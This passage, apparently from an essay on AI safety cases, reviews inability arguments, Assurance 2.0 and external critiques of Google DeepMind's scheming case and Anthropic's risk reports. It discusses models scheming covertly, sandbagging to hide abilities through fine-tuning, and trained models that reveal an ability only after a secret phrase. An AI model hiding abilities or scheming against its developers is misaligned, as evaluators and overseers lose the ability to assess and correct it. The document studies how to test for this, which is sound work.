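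| Proxy task | The model cannot bring a non-expert up to an apprentice's score on practice hacking challenges | The challenges and the pass mark predict real ability | Evaluators may prefer tasks that the model does badly on |
| Test setting | The same holds in an automated test with some human oversight | The chosen settings cover the ways an attacker would use the model | None |
| Result | The model scored no higher than the apprentice baseline | The evaluators brought out the model's full ability | A state may have better training data than the evaluators |

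Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test at least the "easiest" risk models, those that require the least skill from the AI. They reason that a model which cannot enable a basic attack is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. Because they state this assumption, a reader can question it. For example, the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that novices may not know what to ask, so a model that does little for a beginner might still help a specialist.

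They also give no evidence for several side-claims, including that they have identified every important source of weak elicitation. For attacks unlike any already known, they propose monitoring the model after release and switching it off in an emergency. They admit that harm might come faster than the monitors could respond, and that a company would have strong reasons not to withdraw its product.

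This template suited the models of 2024. OpenAI could hardly use it for GPT-6 Astra, which has broken into hardened software, but developers still make inability arguments about abilities their models have not shown.

### Removing doubts one at a time

In eliminative argumentation, the author lists the reasons a claim might be wrong and tries to remove them one by one. Confidence in the claim should grow as the list gets shorter. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, recommend looking for doubts in this way but leave open whether removing a doubt should raise confidence above its original level or only restore it.

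Bayes' rule suggests that the answer depends on whether the author had already allowed for the doubt. In the earlier example, the evaluator was 91 per cent confident that the model lacked an ability after it failed a test that would detect the ability 90 per cent of the time. If she then realises there was a 20 per cent chance that the prompts were too poor to bring the ability out at all, her confidence falls to 78 per cent. If she checks the prompts and finds that they were good, it returns to 91 per cent. A colleague who had allowed for bad prompts from the beginning would have gone from 78 per cent to 91 after the same check.

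Simply counting the removed doubts would be misleading. An author who has removed all eight doubts on a list seems to have finished, but may have missed others. The count also gives a trivial doubt as much weight as a fatal one.

Assurance 2.0, a method by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, has a more demanding aim. They want the author to continue until no credible doubt remains that could change the decision, which they call indefeasible confidence. The work has three stages:

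1. The author builds a positive case, in which the steps follow logically and the evidence is strong enough to treat as established.
2. The author and outside critics look for defeaters, and the author tries to resolve each one.
3. Someone assesses the doubts that remain and decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Until the author resolves a defeater, the claim it casts doubt on counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on that claim, including the top-level one. This standard is nearly as strict as Baron Alderson's rule that the facts must exclude every rational conclusion except guilt. It has a similar difficulty, because people can disagree about which doubts are credible.

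### A checklist and a figure for confidence

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to the template by Goemans and colleagues and wrote a checklist of defeaters in four groups: faulty reasoning, uncertainty about the future, incompleteness, and the biases of the people writing the case. Some of the flaws it lists are easy to miss. An author might use "uplift" in a stricter sense near the top of the argument than further down, so that the lower claims no longer support the upper ones. A developer might cite a test whose designers assumed that AI systems lack the ability in question. The entry for confirmation bias gives the example of a team that notices its proxy task is unusually hard and replaces it with an easier one.

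They estimated how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to hold up by adapting the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Fifty instances of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played the experts, in roles such as economist and policy analyst. Their estimates were between 62 and 73 per cent for seven of the defeaters and 19 per cent for the eighth, the possibility that a model would scheme to get through fine-tuning without revealing what it could do.

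The method gave similar figures in ten repetitions, which Barrett and colleagues consider an advantage over human experts. But fifty instances of one model share its blind spots, so their agreement shows little more than a single answer would. The method did well on 100 forecasting questions whose answers were already known, but nobody can yet check its figures for the defeaters in the same way.

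Barrett and colleagues then calculated how confidence in the parts of a case affects confidence in the whole. The case is a chain, so for a fragment with only seven independent parts, 95 per cent confidence overall requires

p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.993.

Each part would need a probability of about 99.3 per cent. In a case with 50 parts, each would need 99.9 per cent. Another method, which adds up the doubts about each part and does not require the parts to be independent, gives nearly the same answer for the seven-part fragment.

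With this arithmetic, an author who divides one vague step into three explicit ones may get a lower figure, even though the argument has become easier to check. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves advise using such figures only for comparisons, such as finding the weakest part of a case. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of numerical methods and only one had a positive view.

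### Google DeepMind's inability argument

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The company reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

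In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues examined this argument using Assurance 2.0. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They read the case separately, listed defeaters for every step, worked out how a model used inside the company could cause harm, and wrote three opposing cases. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, although the company could comment on a draft. Bloomfield had helped create Assurance 2.0, so the team had some reason to find it useful.

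The reviewers found that the headline claim was broader than the argument for it. The claim was about severe harm in general, while the argument seemed to cover only harm from a model with its own aims. It was unclear whether the claim also covered harm from a model's mistakes, or from a person misusing a model that was also scheming. Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply a definition, which included any single incident that cost more than $1 billion. The case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

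The need for exceptional stealth rested on another premise, that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Google DeepMind labelled the evidence for this "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI models with employees. As a counter-example, they cited a faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike released in July 2024. It crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. They also cited a 2012 software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million, although this is below their own $1 billion threshold.

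These incidents weaken the premise because they show that one bad change can get past ordinary controls and do enormous damage. But both were accidents, and someone trying to cause such damage deliberately might still need considerable skill to get a harmful change through the same controls.

The reviewers found moderate support in the test results for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the tasks Google DeepMind had designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the two abilities in real use. Google DeepMind had itself listed some defeaters, but it did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable. Under Assurance 2.0, these unresolved doubts leave the headline claim unsupported.

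None of this shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro could have caused severe harm, since most of the findings are undercutting defeaters, which weaken the support for a conclusion without showing that it is false. The reviewers couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had written it only as research. They judged it by the standard for a release decision, which may be harsh for an exploratory paper.

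### Anthropic's survey of 16 staff

Anthropic's *Risk Report* for February 2026 includes a much shorter argument about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research and development. Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was very low, because the model was far from able to do all the work. Its tests no longer provided much support for this. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal set of research problems. On another set it scored 0.613, and Anthropic ruled out equivalence to an entry-level researcher only for scores below 0.6.

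Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether, with better supporting software, the model would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. It reported that none of them believed this.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that five of the 16 had at first given some other answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been judging a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR objected to Anthropic counting this as a "no". METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. But Anthropic followed up only on the worrying answers, so the exercise could reduce their number but not increase it.

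The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely", which meant any probability below 50 per cent. An employee who saw a 40 per cent chance that the model could replace a researcher would have given the same answer as one who saw no chance, so sixteen such answers could not show that the probability was very low. The wording may also have influenced the answers, because a heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

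METR found gaps in the reasoning too. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, such as weapons research, without arguing that automation would become dangerous in AI research first. It also considered only full automation. If models ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction of research, progress might still accelerate enormously.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field after months of public use. Without that outside evidence, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. A reader who knew only that METR had endorsed the conclusion would therefore overestimate the strength of Anthropic's case.

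The review depended on Anthropic, which shared the survey questions and other unpublished material and had the right to veto publication. Anthropic allowed a critical review to appear without redactions, which is some evidence of good faith, but the veto makes it harder to know whether other critical reviews were blocked. In future, METR wants Anthropic to be able to redact material but not block publication.

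METR expected Anthropic to correct its description of the survey. The underlying difficulty remained in Anthropic's next report, in August. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic kept its verdict on automated research, but with noticeably less confidence, because its best task-based tests no longer distinguished between models. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*, on thezvi, that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

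### Anthropic's finding on novel weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns whether a model could give a well-resourced team a substitute for the extremely specialised expertise that novel weapons require.

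Anthropic has had to make finer judgments about novel weapons as its models have improved. In February 2026 it judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet give well-resourced groups meaningful help with them, and rated the risk "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". It found that its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of that model's system card, adds that the model could save even experts substantial time. According to gentic.news, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and added protections against both dangers.

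By August, Anthropic was declining to say that its models could replace the scarce human experts needed for a novel weapon, according to the investment site Webull. This is a weaker reassurance than February's, since a model might help specialists a great deal without replacing them. Someone who read only the words "not crossed" in each verdict could easily miss the change.

In September a group of outside reviewers assessed the finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, using only what Anthropic had published. Anthropic based its argument mostly on sessions in which experts and non-experts tried to get dangerous help from the model. It reported that the model fell short in strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and reliable technical guidance.

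The reviewers agreed that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have crossed the threshold, but they thought too much depended on the subjective judgement of a few people. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. If each expert had a 50 per cent chance of noticing the ability in a model that has it, three experts working independently would all miss it one time in eight, while ten would all miss it about one time in 1,000.

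The reviewers also suspected weak elicitation in an automated test of biological design. People in the human baseline could spend two to three hours on the task. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics chip and an allowance of one million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. They recommended giving the model a larger allowance and publishing how its score changed.

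The reviewers' strongest criticism was that Anthropic had not disclosed any outside check of the finding. For some other dangers, such as the model acting on its own, it had given outside organisations a nearly final version to examine. The reviewers suggested that an outside assessor should at least see all the unpublished data behind the CB-2 decision and be able to ask further questions.

Their agreement with Anthropic adds less support than METR's did, because METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself, while these reviewers had only Anthropic's account of the evidence. If that account left out an alarming result, they would have had no way to know.

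### Whether structure or disclosure found the faults

A developer who writes a safety case usually hopes to show that the model is safe. Barrett and colleagues warn that this goal can distort the choice of tests and the interpretation of results. A formal layout may then make the conclusion look better supported than it is. The reviews contain two examples. The paragraph behind Google DeepMind's label "threat modelling and examples" contained much less than the label suggested, and Anthropic's statement that none of its staff thought the model met the threshold left out five different first answers.

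Defenders of safety cases can reply that reviewers found these faults because the developers had written down their reasoning. Google DeepMind attached its label to a particular premise, so the reviewers knew what the evidence was supposed to prove and could check whether it did. If the company had said only that experts considered the model safe, the reviewers would have had much less to examine.

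This is a good argument for publishing the reasoning, but a weaker argument for using any particular notation. Anthropic had not set out its arguments about automated research or novel weapons in CAE, and reviewers still found serious faults in both. METR's most damaging findings came from survey details that Anthropic had shared privately. Even the team that reviewed Google DeepMind's case found grounds for rejecting it very early, before most of the structured work.

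Setting the argument out in full probably helps most with finding what is missing. A reader can easily overlook the lack of an argument that AI research is a good indicator for other fields, because nothing on the page looks wrong. An author who had to write a side-claim for that step would have noticed that it needed support. Writing side-claims would also have made it harder for Google DeepMind to rest a broad claim about severe harm on an argument about scheming.

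Neither a notation nor a careful reading can reveal that a factual premise is false. In February, Anthropic's case that there was little risk from known weapons relied partly on classifiers that block dangerous requests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company later disclosed that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers had not been running on all the chats they were supposed to cover. Anthropic found no evidence of misuse. The written argument gave readers no sign of the gap, and finding it required checking the system itself.

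Barrett and colleagues hope that the biases of developers and critics will largely cancel out, as those of defence lawyers and prosecutors are supposed to in court. The team that reviewed Google DeepMind's case set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy. But a court has a judge or jury to decide the case, while an AI developer usually decides for itself which objections to accept.

The reviews cannot show whether setting an argument out in full makes the verdict more accurate. METR and the September reviewers agreed with Anthropic's conclusions, and the team that examined Google DeepMind's case did not establish what Gemini 2.5 Pro could do. But the reviews did give readers better reasons to trust or doubt each argument, and this could change a decision. A conclusion may be probable enough to justify ordinary precautions but not well enough supported to justify removing a safeguard.

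### Testing whether structure improves accuracy

To measure accuracy, researchers would need cases in which they already know the answer. They could train some models to have a harmless ability, such as translating an invented language, but to show it only after a secret phrase. Other models would not have the ability. The researchers would then run the same imperfect tests on every model and give the results to teams of writers.

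Half of the teams would argue for a verdict in ordinary prose. The others would use CAE and list their defeaters, with the same time limit. Readers who didn't know whether the model had the ability would each receive one document and the full test results, then estimate the probability that it did. Giving every reader the results would separate the effect of structure from the effect of disclosure.

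The researchers could score each probability estimate by squaring its difference from 1 if the model has the ability, or from 0 if it doesn't. An estimate of 90 per cent would score 0.01 if the model has the ability and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If setting the argument out in full raised the share of correct verdicts from 65 to 80 per cent, the researchers would need about 140 independent verdicts in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. This study should cost far less than a laboratory trial with novices.

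Some of the cases should deliberately include weak evidence. If readers of the structured versions were more confident about these cases but no more accurate, the structure would be making the evidence seem stronger than it is. The researchers could also plant faults, such as a missing survey answer counted as a "no", and see whether readers of the structured versions found more of them than other readers did.

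Real developers also have a commercial interest in the answer. To imitate this, the researchers could promise half of the writers in each group a bonus if readers concluded that the model lacked the ability, whether or not that was true. If structure improved accuracy only when writers were not offered a bonus, it would do little to make developers' verdicts about their own models more reliable.
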